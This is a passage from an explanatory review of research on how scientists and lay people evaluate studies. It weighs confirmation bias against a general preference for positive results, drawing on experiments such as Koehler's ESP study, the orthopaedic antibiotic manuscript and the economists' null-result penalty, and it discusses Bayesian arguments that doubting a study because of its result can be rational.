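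Kaplan interviewed ten undergraduates who had taken a statistics course, nine of whom had earned an A. She first asked for their opinions on the subject matter, then gave them a father's email about a trial of heart medication, a study of diet and heart disease, and a summary of a real ganzfeld experiment that Bem and Honorton published in 1994. No student brought up the design of the medication or diet studies unprompted, but students tended to look for problems in the design of the ganzfeld study.

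That study had reported a significant effect when senders watched film clips and none when they looked at still pictures, so believers and disbelievers each faced a result that conflicted with their view. Two students who believed in ESP blamed the failure with still pictures on novice receivers, who might have been guessing, but novices could have weakened the result for film clips too. The students who did not believe in ESP mainly objected that receivers chose from only four targets, and one wanted 30. Kaplan calculated that with 30 targets and 450 trials, a success rate of about 6 per cent would have been as statistically convincing as the published result. Yet students said they would need success rates of between 45 and 95 per cent to be persuaded, so using more targets would probably not have changed their minds.

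Two of the students said they could find no flaws in the study. Others asked whether anyone had repeated the experiment, which is a sensible question about a surprising result. The students were able to criticise a study's design, but mostly did so when they disliked its conclusion. The interviews were a small pilot and Kaplan's students were not scientists, but they offer a plausible account of how the same methods can look better or worse depending on the conclusion.

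### Whether evaluators still notice weak methods

An evaluator can favour results they agree with and still distinguish good methods from bad. The written comments in Koehler's second experiment are mixed evidence that his scientists did so. Most comments were negative, and across sceptics and parapsychologists together, the better study did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the worse one. Sceptics criticised the better study less, but parapsychologists criticised both equally.

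If either camp had a larger agreement effect, it was therefore the sceptics, and only their comments reflected the quality of the method. These findings are compatible, since reviewers can respond to both the method and the result. The blog post calls the combination odd and suggests that sceptics who had given a good study a low mark might then have struggled to justify the mark in detail. The parapsychologists' comments are harder to interpret, because specialists in a technique may be able to find fault with any example of it. If so, the number of criticisms is a poor measure of whether they noticed the differences in method.

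In a larger experiment, reported in *Seeing What You Believe*, Kares, Vesper and colleagues gave 723 psychology undergraduates a summary of a fictional study with left-leaning or right-leaning findings and a strong or weak method. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Students rated findings that suited their politics as more credible, but the quality of the method also had a strong and consistent influence on their ratings. The experiment found no sign that the political preference was larger for weak studies than for strong ones.

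If the effects of a study's method and its agreement with the evaluator's beliefs simply add together, an evaluator could rank studies quite well when they all have the same kind of result and badly when the results differ. An agreeable study with a mediocre method might be rated above a contrary study with a better one, if the effect of agreement is larger than the effect of the difference in methods. In addition, the ratings by Kares and colleagues are of credibility, which can legitimately depend on what the reader already knows about the subject.

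### Astrology and other disreputable subjects

ESP has two organised camps of researchers, but astrology has hardly any defenders among psychologists. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) had psychologists rate research abstracts on astrology and other topics, and presented the results as further evidence of confirmation bias within scientific psychology. Their experiment varied both the topic and the conclusion, which improves on the obesity experiment with homeopathic sulphur, where the treatment changed but the result did not. Varying both helps separate a general disdain for astrology, which would lower the ratings of every study of it, from bias against its claims, which would lead psychologists to rate studies that support astrology lower than studies that don't.

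Using astrology as the topic also helps separate confirmation bias from positive-outcome bias, a general preference for positive results. A study that supports astrology reports an effect, and a study that counts against it normally reports none. Positive-outcome bias would favour the first, while most psychologists' beliefs would favour the second, so positive-outcome bias cannot explain a preference for the negative study. However, few psychologists believe in astrology, so an experimenter would struggle to find enough believers to test whether they show the reverse preference.

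The published lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* describes a similar experiment, in which psychologists judged virtually identical studies for and against astrology. The lecture says they were more critical of the study against astrology, but its argument makes sense only if they were more critical of the study in favour. The researchers who ran the experiment had complained of a "double standard" towards borderline subjects, but the lecture defends the psychologists, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Koehler also thought the agreement effect might be defensible on similar grounds.

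Psychologists are mostly sceptical of parapsychology, but measuring their beliefs can reveal differences among them. In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two almost identical abstracts, one presented as parapsychology and the other as neuroscience. Among those who read the parapsychology version, people more open to such phenomena rated it higher. If the word "parapsychology" had simply made the abstract less convincing, all of its readers should have marked it down to a similar degree. However, people who are open to parapsychology may also differ in other ways that could explain the correlation, such as how much of its research they have read.

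### A political conclusion in Norway

ESP and astrology are marginal to most scientists' work, but Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations*, studied a subject central to social science, relations between majority and minority groups. Researchers in this field use two broad theories. Contact theory holds that prejudice declines when people from different groups meet, while conflict theory emphasises competition between groups. Contact theory leans left-liberal, since it suggests that hostility to immigrants is largely prejudice and that well-designed programmes can reduce it.

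Norwegian researchers evaluated an invented randomised trial of dialogue meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Every researcher saw the same design, but the experimenters randomly assigned them to read that participants came away with either more or less liberal attitudes. Researchers who read that attitudes became more liberal rated the design higher on both quality and relevance.

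The researchers also evaluated an invented study of robots in elderly care, again with a randomised conclusion, but the conclusion made no similar difference to their evaluations. This suggests that they were not just responding to any change in a study's findings. However, the robot study was qualitative and the refugee study was a randomised trial, so the two differed in method as well as political content. Both versions of the refugee study reported a change in attitudes, so positive-outcome bias is unlikely to explain the main result.

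The experiment's interpretation depends on what Norwegian social scientists believe. Finseraas reports in *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen*, the slides for a later talk, that 82 per cent of them support one of four left-leaning parties, compared with 44 per cent of voters. Only 17 per cent disagree that immigration policy should be more liberal, compared with 47 per cent of the population. These figures describe the profession far better than a journal's reviewer list does, but they do not measure whether a given evaluator expected dialogue meetings to work. A researcher might support liberal immigration policy while doubting that a few meetings change anyone's mind.

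Finseraas concludes that the evaluators used the study's result, which was irrelevant, to judge the quality of the research. A defender of the evaluators could reply that they knew the earlier evidence on contact and found the contrary result surprising. Their politics and their knowledge of the literature favored the same result, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

An experiment that measures only scientists' beliefs can't separate the effect of what they believed from the effect of what they hoped. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies that tried to separate the two, with a total of 4,010 politically partisan participants. The researchers compared evaluations by people who knew a study's results with evaluations by people who did not, and modelled preferences and prior beliefs separately. Preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the evaluations of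 people who knew the results. If scientists are similar, asking them only what they expect would miss the bias from their preferences, and excluding those with an obvious stake would still leave the bias from prior beliefs.

The profession's lopsided politics matter for editors who rely on several referees. If four in five potential referees lean the same way, a third or fourth will usually make the same error as the first. Finseraas lists possible consequences, including that academic discussion fails to correct ideological bias and that researchers become falsely confident that they have clear answers.

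### Students and violent video games

Lay people behave similarly when asked about a scientific dispute. Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, surveyed 662 students in Innsbruck about violent video games. He left out psychology students, who might have learned about the research in class. The students first rated the games' effect on aggression from −5 (strongly reduce it) to 5 (strongly increase it). He classed the 397 who gave a positive number as believers and the other 265 as sceptics.

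All of them then read short summaries of two invented studies, one of which found an effect and one of which found none. They rated from 1 to 7 how convincing each study was and how likely it was to replicate, meaning that other researchers would get the same result. Averaging the two ratings gave these scores:

| | Study finding an effect | Study finding no effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
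| Believers | 4.71 | 3.21 | 1.50 |
| Sceptics | 3.36 | 4.15 | −0.79 |

If version A is the study that found an effect, the average agreement effect is about 1.15 points and the general preference for that study is about 0.36. The summaries described different methods, an experiment with 273 people for the study that found an effect and an online survey of 465 teenagers who rated their own aggressiveness for the other. Experiments are usually better evidence of cause and effect, which may account for the general preference. The difference in methods wouldn't explain why the two camps disagreed about which study was better, unless believers value experiments more than the other camp does.

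Each student's position on the scale from −5 to 5 strongly predicted how much better they rated one study than the other (a standardised coefficient of 0.50, where 0 would mean no relation). Strength of belief had a similar effect among Koehler's graduate students, although Greitemeyer measured beliefs instead of supplying them. He also checked for self-interest, because people who play violent games have a reason to hope the games are harmless. Once he took the students' beliefs into account, the amount they played made only a small difference to their ratings (−0.07), just short of statistical significance.

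As in the death penalty experiments, the opinions of the students who rated the studies so differently still moved closer together. Believers' average opinion fell from 2.42 to 2.02 and sceptics' rose from −0.97 to −0.65, though each group reported becoming more convinced of its original view. Some of the movement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of high and low scores to be less extreme when measured again.

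### Comparing experts with lay people

These experiments cannot show whether the experts were more biased than the students, although the measured effect was larger among the experts. Mahoney's referees rated the methods of the version that agreed with their views 1.8 points higher on a scale with a range of 6, a gap of 30 per cent of the scale. The agreement effect among Greitemeyer's students was 1.15 points on a scale with the same range, or 19 per cent.

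Researchers often divide such gaps by the standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings within a group, so that they can compare results from different scales. The referees' gap was larger before this adjustment but is smaller after it, at about 0.8 standard deviations compared with about 0.9 for the students, because the referees disagreed widely with one another. Both calculations are valid, and the difference between the groups is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for Mahoney's 26 referees.

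The tasks would differ even if their results were converted to the same units. The referees read a manuscript and rated its methods, whereas the students read a few sentences and rated how convincing the study was. A short summary leaves more for the reader to fill in, and asking whether a study is convincing encourages people to consider their earlier beliefs. The students also saw the two opposing studies together, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. Mahoney's result comes only from referees presumed to share one view, and it may include a general preference for one version of the manuscript.

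The conference poster *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) made a fairer comparison by giving scientists and undergraduates the same hypothetical findings, which varied in design and strength. Both groups recognised weak results from correlational studies, but only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised weak results from experiments. Beliefs about the hypotheses nevertheless influenced the scientists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'.

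Expertise seems to have improved one part of the judgment without protecting the other from bias. But it may not have caused the psychologists' larger bias. Psychologists probably have firmer opinions about psychological hypotheses than undergraduates do, and Koehler's first experiment suggests that firmer opinions would produce a larger agreement effect even among people with the same training. To test whether expertise itself matters, an experimenter would have to compare scientists and students who hold the same belief equally strongly.

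## Whether reviewers favour agreeable results or merely positive ones

Epstein's hoax on social work journals could not separate confirmation bias from positive-outcome bias, because the version of the paper that the profession presumably disliked was also the one in which the treatment failed. The same problem affects any experiment in which the result that contradicts reviewers' beliefs is also the one that reports no effect.

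Referees could easily come to prefer positive results in general. A study may find no effect because there is none, or because the sample was too small or the measurements too crude to detect one, and a referee often can't tell which. Editors may also think that readers would rather hear about treatments that work. Neither reason depends on what the referee already believed about the treatment.

The word "positive" causes some confusion. Mahoney called one of his main versions negative, although it reported as large an effect as the other. Researchers who study positive-outcome bias usually call a result positive if it reports an effect and null if it reports none.

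### A design that separates the two

Comparing evaluators with opposing beliefs separates the two biases, as with the death penalty ratings. The table below adds evaluators who are undecided. In it, *g* is the general preference for positive results and *a* the agreement effect, and the two simply add together:

| Evaluator's prior belief | Positive result is | Null result is | Rating of positive version minus null version |
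|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an effect | agreeable | contrary | *g* + *a* |
| Undecided | neither | neither | *g* |
| Expects no effect | contrary | agreeable | *g* − *a* |

An experiment confined to the top row, as Epstein's presumably was, measures only the sum. The undecided are useful because they show *g* directly.

An easier method is to choose a question on which opinion is evenly divided. If a share *s* of the evaluators expects an effect and the rest expect none, the average gap is *g* + (2*s* − 1)*a*. When *s* is one half, the agreement effects cancel out and the average gap equals *g*, so researchers don't need to ask the evaluators what they believe.

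### Surgeons and an invented antibiotic trial

Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues came close to using this method in an experiment on reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, published in 2010. They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after surgery. According to the Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009), it was a blinded randomised trial at several hospitals with 3,308 patients. All the patients received antibiotics before a joint replacement or spine operation, and half continued to receive them for 24 hours afterwards. One version of the manuscript reported fewer infections with one of the regimens, and the other reported no difference. Leopold picked the question because surgeons were still debating it and either answer would matter to patients, according to Science News' *Journal bias*, a report from the congress where he presented the findings.

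The journals had told reviewers that they might receive a test manuscript during the year and had let them opt out, but did not identify the manuscript. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one version or the other, and 210 returned reviews. Both versions contained the same five deliberate errors in the same places.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* | 98% | 71% |
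| Recommended publication, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* | 97% | 90% |
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors found, both journals | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average methods score, both journals | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The differences in errors found (*p* < 0.001) and methods scores (*p* = 0.005) are more troubling than the difference in recommendations. An editor might defend a preference for publishing newsworthy results, but that wouldn't justify scoring the methods differently when the methods sections were identical. Readers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors as the other readers, though they still missed more than four in five. Similarly, more of Mahoney's referees noticed his misprint when they disliked the results.

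The figures don't support the congress abstract's conclusion that the bias was present at one journal and absent at the other. The odds of a favourable recommendation were 20.4 times as high for the positive version at the first journal and 3.4 times as high at the second, but both estimates are very imprecise because hardly anyone rejected the positive version. The first ratio is six times the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 87. Reviewers for the two journals may have behaved differently, or the difference may be due to chance, especially as many of them regularly reviewed for both.

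If surgeons' opinions were evenly divided, the gaps in the table measure positive-outcome bias alone. But nobody asked the reviewers for their opinions, and a debate in the literature does not guarantee an even split among the people who review for two journals. Surgeons who already prescribed the regimen that did better in the positive version would have found that version agreeable as well as positive. Some agreement effect may therefore be mixed in, though probably much less than in an experiment on a committed school of thought. The usual reason for marking down a null result, that the study was too small, is also weak here, since a trial with 3,308 patients should easily have detected a difference large enough to matter.

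### Real submissions

Studies of real manuscripts found less preference for positive results. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found that the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, the journal with the larger gap, accepted submissions with positive results and other submissions at similar rates. Olson, Rennie and colleagues (2002), in *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, likewise found no significant difference in publication between submitted manuscripts with positive results and others. After adjustment for the studies' design and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96.

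These findings needn't contradict the experiment. Editors make the final decision and may discount a reviewer's less favourable view of a null result. Authors also choose what to submit. *The role of results in deciding to publish* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) surveyed authors, reviewers and editors, and found that authors were more likely to write up and submit significant results than non-significant ones. If authors submit null results only from their best studies, those manuscripts should do better than the rest, so equal acceptance rates could hide a penalty for null results. The experiment avoids this problem because the two versions of its manuscript were equally good, but it used only that one manuscript, while the studies of real submissions covered many.

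### Psychologists

Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, ran a preregistered test of reviewers for a psychology conference they organised in 2015. They added an invented abstract to the real submissions and randomly varied whether its main result was statistically significant and whether it described an original study or a replication. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers gave the significant version an overall recommendation about one point higher on a ten-point scale (*p* = 0.039). Originality made no difference. Elson and colleagues doubted that an effect of this size would have changed acceptance rates much.

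The bias in recommendations was clearly smaller than among the orthopaedic reviewers. But if the groups were roughly equal in size, a *p* of 0.039 from 127 people corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the orthopaedic methods scores.

Abstracts were limited to 300 words, so reviewers had little except the result to go on, which could have increased any bias. But the reviewers also belonged to a community unusually concerned about publication bias, which could have reduced it. The conference's keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about such problems.

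Later work suggests that psychologists may now distinguish between a study's quality and its prospects. Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, asked 800 psychology academics and students to rate the quality of an abstract. The researchers varied the sample size (54 or 540), whether the results were significant, and whether the statistics contained an error. The larger sample raised the ratings, but significance did not, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They had planned a study large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so they would almost certainly have detected one of 0.4.

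The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* reports that clinical psychologists in the experiment with 16 invented abstracts, mentioned earlier, considered abstracts with non-significant results less likely to be submitted, read or cited. Further reflection did not change their answers. They did not penalise results that contradicted the abstract's hypothesis, although Louis Schiekiera, who led the research, had expected contradictory results to matter more because of past debates about confirmation bias. This finding is evidence against the idea that researchers simply like to see hypotheses confirmed, but weaker evidence about the influence of their own beliefs.

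Reviewers may also misjudge their own reasons for rejecting a paper. Augusteijn and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Atkinson and colleagues gave reviewers a manuscript with one of three levels of statistical significance. Reviewers were three times less likely to reject the version with the most significant result (*p* < 0.01) than the other two. Those who rejected the less significant versions often believed they did so because of the design, which was the same in all three.

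### Economists and the null result penalty

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues ran a larger test on economists in *The Null Result Penalty* (2022; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024). They invited 14,087 researchers from leading departments, and 480 took part. Each read four short descriptions of studies. One described a trial in which 594 of 1,188 low-income students received $8,000 towards university costs. Half the economists who saw it read that the money had raised the share of students completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 2.9 points in both cases, so only the first result was statistically significant.

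The economists rated a study's chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower when its result was null. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 lower. Journal editors penalised null results about as much as doctoral students did, so publishing experience doesn't seem to remove the penalty. The low response rate leaves some doubt about how well the volunteers represent economists, but it can't explain the difference in ratings between randomly assigned versions.

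Chopra and colleagues also came close to the two-by-two design. A third of the descriptions included an expert forecast of a large effect, a third included an expert forecast of an effect close to zero, and the rest included no forecast. These forecasts work much like the beliefs Koehler supplied to his graduate students. Economists penalised a null result about as much when experts had predicted one as when there was no forecast. If they merely preferred results that matched expectations, they should have favoured the null result when experts had predicted it. When experts had predicted a large effect, a null result lost a further 6.3 points.

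The published estimates imply a penalty of roughly 13 points when experts expected no effect and 18 when they expected a large one. If the forecast stands in for the evaluator's belief, *g* is about 15 points and *a* only about 2. The estimate of *a* is uncertain because the difference between the two penalties was not quite significant (*p* = 0.073), and it is probably too low because other people's forecasts are a weak substitute for one's own belief. It also concerns only chances of publication. The forecasts had no detectable influence on rated quality, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

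Some of the penalty was a reaction to statistical significance itself. The researchers told some economists the standard error and others the *p*-value, and the quality penalty was about a third of a standard deviation larger among those given *p*-values. Economists' beliefs about student aid don't depend on which number they are shown, so those beliefs don't explain the difference. In a further experiment, 95 doctoral students and early-career researchers judged null results to be 1.27 standard deviations less precisely estimated than significant ones, although the standard errors were identical.

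### Both preferences measured together

In *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, Allard and Clavien (2023) measured people's own beliefs, so they could estimate both the preference for agreeable results and the preference for positive ones. The participants were 736 Americans and 1,160 Britons recruited online, not scientists, and were asked to imagine that they were science journalists. Each first said how plausible a hypothesis was, for example that a new drug lowers blood pressure, then read about two experiments with opposite results and decided how much weight to give each in an article. The experiments also differed at random in sample size and in whether they had a control group.

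In the British sample, participants who were undecided about the hypothesis gave an experiment 0.37 points more weight on a five-point scale when it was the one with the positive result. This preference grew by 0.29 for each step of belief, from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), which implies a preference of 0.95 for a firm believer and −0.21 for a firm disbeliever. Someone who thought the hypothesis probably false would still slightly favour the positive result, by 0.08. The earlier American study gave similar but less certain estimates of 0.21 for the undecided and 0.25 for each step.

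Participants valued good methods. A control group added 0.25 points and a larger sample added 0.34. But for someone who thought the hypothesis was probably true, a positive result added 0.66, slightly more than the 0.59 for both methodological advantages together.

A journalist may reasonably give more space to a treatment that works, so these weights are not ratings of quality. When the researchers told participants that a boss or colleague wanted stories that would sell, the preference for positive results rose by a further 0.49. All five topics were also things most people would like to succeed, including a psychological therapy and small loans to reduce poverty. Some of what looks like a preference for positive results may therefore be a preference for good news. The experiment shows that the two influences can affect the same people at once, but its figures can't be assumed to apply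 to journal referees.

### What remains of the referee evidence

Epstein's hoaxes are much weaker evidence of confirmation bias than they first appear, because positive-outcome bias could account for much of the gap he found. Acceptance rates in the first hoax differed by 39 percentage points, but a null result lowered the rate by 27 points at one of the orthopaedic journals, on a question chosen because opinion was unsettled.

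The rival explanation, that reviewers merely favour positive results, is a weak objection to Mahoney's experiment and the one on student activists, because both main versions in each experiment reported an effect. It also cannot explain the lower importance ratings of the homeopathic obesity treatment, since both versions of that paper had the same result. Koehler's sceptics are the hardest for it to explain, because they preferred the null result. A strong general preference for positive results should have made their agreement effect look smaller than the parapsychologists', but it was, if anything, larger.

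The agreement effect therefore holds up, but the referee evidence that clearly isolates it is small and old. The evidence that referees prefer positive results is more recent and comes from many more people, though psychologists' ratings of quality now seem less affected. None of these experiments both measured journal referees' beliefs about a question and gave them positive and null versions of a manuscript on it, so the relative size of the two biases among referees is largely a guess. It probably varies by field. Where most referees expect a treatment to work, both biases count against a null result, and where most expect it to fail, the biases partly cancel out.

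## When it is reasonable to doubt a study because of its result

Reviewers who trust a study less because it contradicts their beliefs sometimes have good reason. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported experiments in which people seemed to sense the future. In one, 100 participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and were right 53.1 per cent of the time, significantly more often than chance. A reader who suspected a flaw or a fluke simply because they did not believe in ESP was probably right. Ten laboratories later repeated the experiment with 2,115 participants, who succeeded in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials (Eidels, 2023, *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*).

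Koehler argued in 1993 that it can be rational to doubt a study because of its result. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) summarise his argument in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*. People seldom know whether a source is reliable, so a new report should change their beliefs about both the source and the hypothesis. If the report conflicts with something they have good reason to believe, they should trust its source less. Even Lord and colleagues accepted much of this in their 1979 death penalty paper. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that the paper defends people who judge studies by their expectations, and compares them to readers who doubt reports of herbal cures for cancer.

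### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The new odds on a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure of a hypothesis and thinks that 70 per cent of studies with these methods are sound. A sound study reports the truth 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. If the reviewer read 1,000 studies like this, each on a hypothesis held with the same confidence, they should expect roughly these numbers:

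| | Agreeable result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound study, reviewer's belief true | 567 | 63 |
| Sound study, reviewer's belief false | 7 | 63 |
| Unsound study, reviewer's belief true | 135 | 135 |
| Unsound study, reviewer's belief false | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 724 | 276 |

Among studies with agreeable results, 79 per cent are sound (574 of 724), compared with only 46 per cent of those with contrary results (126 of 276). The reviewer should therefore trust a study much less after a contrary result, even though the methods are the same. An undecided reviewer should remain 70 per cent confident that the study is sound whatever the result, because a sound study would be equally likely to produce either one.

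The gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 7 if the reviewer is only 60 per cent sure of the hypothesis. Bayes' rule therefore predicts a larger agreement effect among people with stronger beliefs. Koehler found this pattern among graduate students, but it doesn't show that the effect is a mistake.

### Counting a belief twice

The reviewer should also become less confident in the hypothesis. It is true in 198 of the 276 cases with a contrary result, so confidence should fall from 90 to 72 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. The reviewer starts at 9 to 1. The chance of a contrary result is 22 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 78 per cent if it is false, so the odds drop to about 2.5 to 1.

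Suppose a reviewer lowers their estimate of the chance that a study is sound from 70 to 46 per cent because its result is surprising. They then use the 46 per cent to decide how far the result should move them from their original 90 per cent confidence in the hypothesis. They end at 81 per cent, having moved only half as far as they should. They have counted their belief in the hypothesis twice, because the 46 per cent already reflects it. They should instead weigh the result using the 70 per cent, their estimate before they saw the result.

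Lord and colleagues described this kind of error in a passage that Jern and colleagues quote. They say their students' "sin" was a readiness to use evidence they had already processed in a biased way to strengthen the belief that had justified the bias. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a later mathematical model of this idea by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. In one example, a politician's supporters discount any evidence of corruption by a fixed factor before applying Bayes' rule.

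The error grows when the evidence is mixed. If the reviewer reads two separate studies with opposite results, the results should cancel out and leave confidence at 90 per cent. A reviewer who counts the belief twice each time ends at 95 per cent if the contrary study comes first and 96 per cent if it comes last. An opponent who starts at 10 per cent and makes the same mistake ends at 4 or 5 per cent, so the two disagree more after reading the same papers. The order of the studies should also make no difference, though its effect here is small. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, assumes that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

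People can also make a related error without wanting to protect their opinions. Pilgrim and colleagues model someone who correctly revises two beliefs after each report, one about the claim and one about the source's reliability, but then forgets that the two are connected. In their example, Alice has no view on vaccine safety until her neighbour Bob starts telling her every week that vaccines are dangerous. Each warning makes her slightly more worried, and her worry makes Bob seem better informed, which gives his next warning more weight. In their simulations, a reliable source is right 75 per cent of the time, an unreliable one is right half the time, and a source usually has an even chance of being reliable. With those numbers, five warnings should raise Alice's belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50 to 89 per cent. If she forgets the connection, it rises to 94 per cent. A scientist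 who reads a series of papers from one laboratory is in a similar position.

Pilgrim and colleagues think nobody could avoid such shortcuts entirely. To keep track of every connection among 300 yes-or-no beliefs, a person would have to store about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Treating the beliefs as independent cuts this to 600. On this account, confirmation bias is a side effect of a sensible way to save memory. That may excuse the bias in everyday life, but a referee considering one manuscript and one hypothesis has only a few connections to remember.

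### Rational readers who move apart

Two reviewers with opposite beliefs who both follow the worked example correctly will never change their beliefs in opposite directions, because they agree about how likely each result is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. But people who polarise after reading the same evidence have not necessarily made a mistake.

Jern and colleagues showed that rational people can diverge after seeing the same evidence, if that evidence depends on something besides the hypothesis and they hold different beliefs about it. Suppose Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, and Bob thinks Jones is, so they will reasonably draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. When Jern and colleagues assigned probabilities to such situations at random, people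 diverged in between 5 and 12 per cent of cases.

They offer two ways this could have happened in the death penalty experiment. In one, study results depend on whether most experts are right. Studies usually find the truth if they are, but if they aren't, the experts' bias counteracts the evidence and a study is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose Alice is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80 per cent sure that most experts disagree with her. She then reads two studies with opposite results. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, and if they are wrong, she is probably right, so her confidence that the death penalty deters murder should rise to 88 per cent. Bob is 80 per cent sure that it does not deter murder and 80 per cent sure that most experts think it does, so the same two studies should make him more confident that it does not.

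Jern and colleagues call this explanation only plausible, because nobody asked the students in 1979 what they thought of the experts. It would also apply poorly to professional referees, because many of them share the consensus of their field and know that they do.

To control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues invented a medical problem and gave it to 417 people online. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease had been among similar patients. Participants judged which class was more likely, then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one condition, the result supporting the likelier class named a common disease and the other result named a rare one. The result naming the rare disease was probably wrong, so participants should have become more confident in their first judgment. In another condition, the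 results should have made them less confident, and in a control condition, their confidence should not have changed.

When the researchers reminded participants that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 per cent of those who should have become more confident did so, compared with 22 per cent in the control condition. Of those who should have become less confident, 63 per cent did, compared with 39 per cent in the control condition. Participants evidently responded to the right information, but many still answered wrongly. Without the reminder, those who should have become more confident most often became less confident. The problem was also deliberately dull, so the results can't show how people reason about a theory on which they have staked their careers.

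Jern and colleagues think that some responses to contrary evidence are irrational. A reader who decides that a contrary study is probably wrong must still allow for a small chance that it is right, and will become overconfident if they disregard it entirely. In the worked example, someone who reads two conflicting studies and discards the contrary one ends up 97 per cent confident instead of 90. Jern and colleagues also describe a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green, which no set of background beliefs can justify.

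### What counts as a bias

In a review of research on bias and motivated reasoning, Hahn and Harris (2014) extend this defence by arguing that a way of reasoning is worryingly biased only if it leads to errors in one direction on average, does so across a broad range of situations, and makes people's beliefs less accurate than some available alternative would. An experiment in which people treat a few pieces of information unequally does not establish any of this. Hahn and Harris also argue that evenly balanced evidence from other people can reasonably change someone's beliefs, because a surprising message should lower trust in the person who gives it. Many psychologists assume that balanced evidence should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged.

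They support this with a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which rational agents learn from the world and from one another, and judge one another's reliability by what each one says. Some agents end up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagrees. But most reach the truth, so judging reliability this way may still serve the group well even though it fails badly for a minority.

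Researchers on political bias have faced the same objection. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, Clark and colleagues, 2019) responds to Jonathan Baron and John Jost, who had argued that the 51 pooled experiments on American politics measured rational updating instead of bias.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, give several replies to the Bayesian defence. One is that weighing new evidence against old is rational only if the old evidence was gathered sensibly, and people often choose which sources to trust. If poorly gathered evidence has led the reviewer in the worked example to a false belief, 63 of the 78 studies with contrary results (81 per cent) are sound, yet the reviewer gives each a 46 per cent chance of being sound. Only 7 of the 22 studies with agreeable results (32 per cent) are sound, yet the reviewer gives each a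 79 per cent chance. These errors do little harm if the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, as the reviewer assumes. But if a whole field is overconfident, its referees will regularly mistake good researchers who challenge its beliefs for bad ones.

Hutmacher and colleagues also describe a rival standard of rationality, under which people should judge a study's rigour without regard to whether they like its conclusion. They doubt that experiments can settle which standard is right, because an experiment can show whether people follow Bayes' rule but not whether they should. Even if each person's doubts are reasonable, people who interpret the same evidence differently will find it hard to resolve their disagreements by argument.

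Another problem with the defence is that it justifies the influence of beliefs but not of preferences. A reviewer's hope that a theory is true is not evidence about whether a study went wrong. In the four experiments described earlier that modelled beliefs and preferences separately, both influenced people's evaluations, so Bayes' rule can justify at most part of the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues caution that the separation may be imperfect, since people may believe something because they want it to be true.

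### Which findings the defence covers

When people are asked how far they trust a study, they can reasonably use everything they know, including their reasons for doubting its result. This defence applies well to the Austrian students who rated how convincing two studies of video games were, and to the American students who rated the credibility of political findings. The size of the gap between their ratings of studies they agreed with and studies they disagreed with cannot show that anyone reasoned badly unless researchers also know how confident the students were in their views and how reliable they thought such studies were. Most of the experiments did not collect this information.

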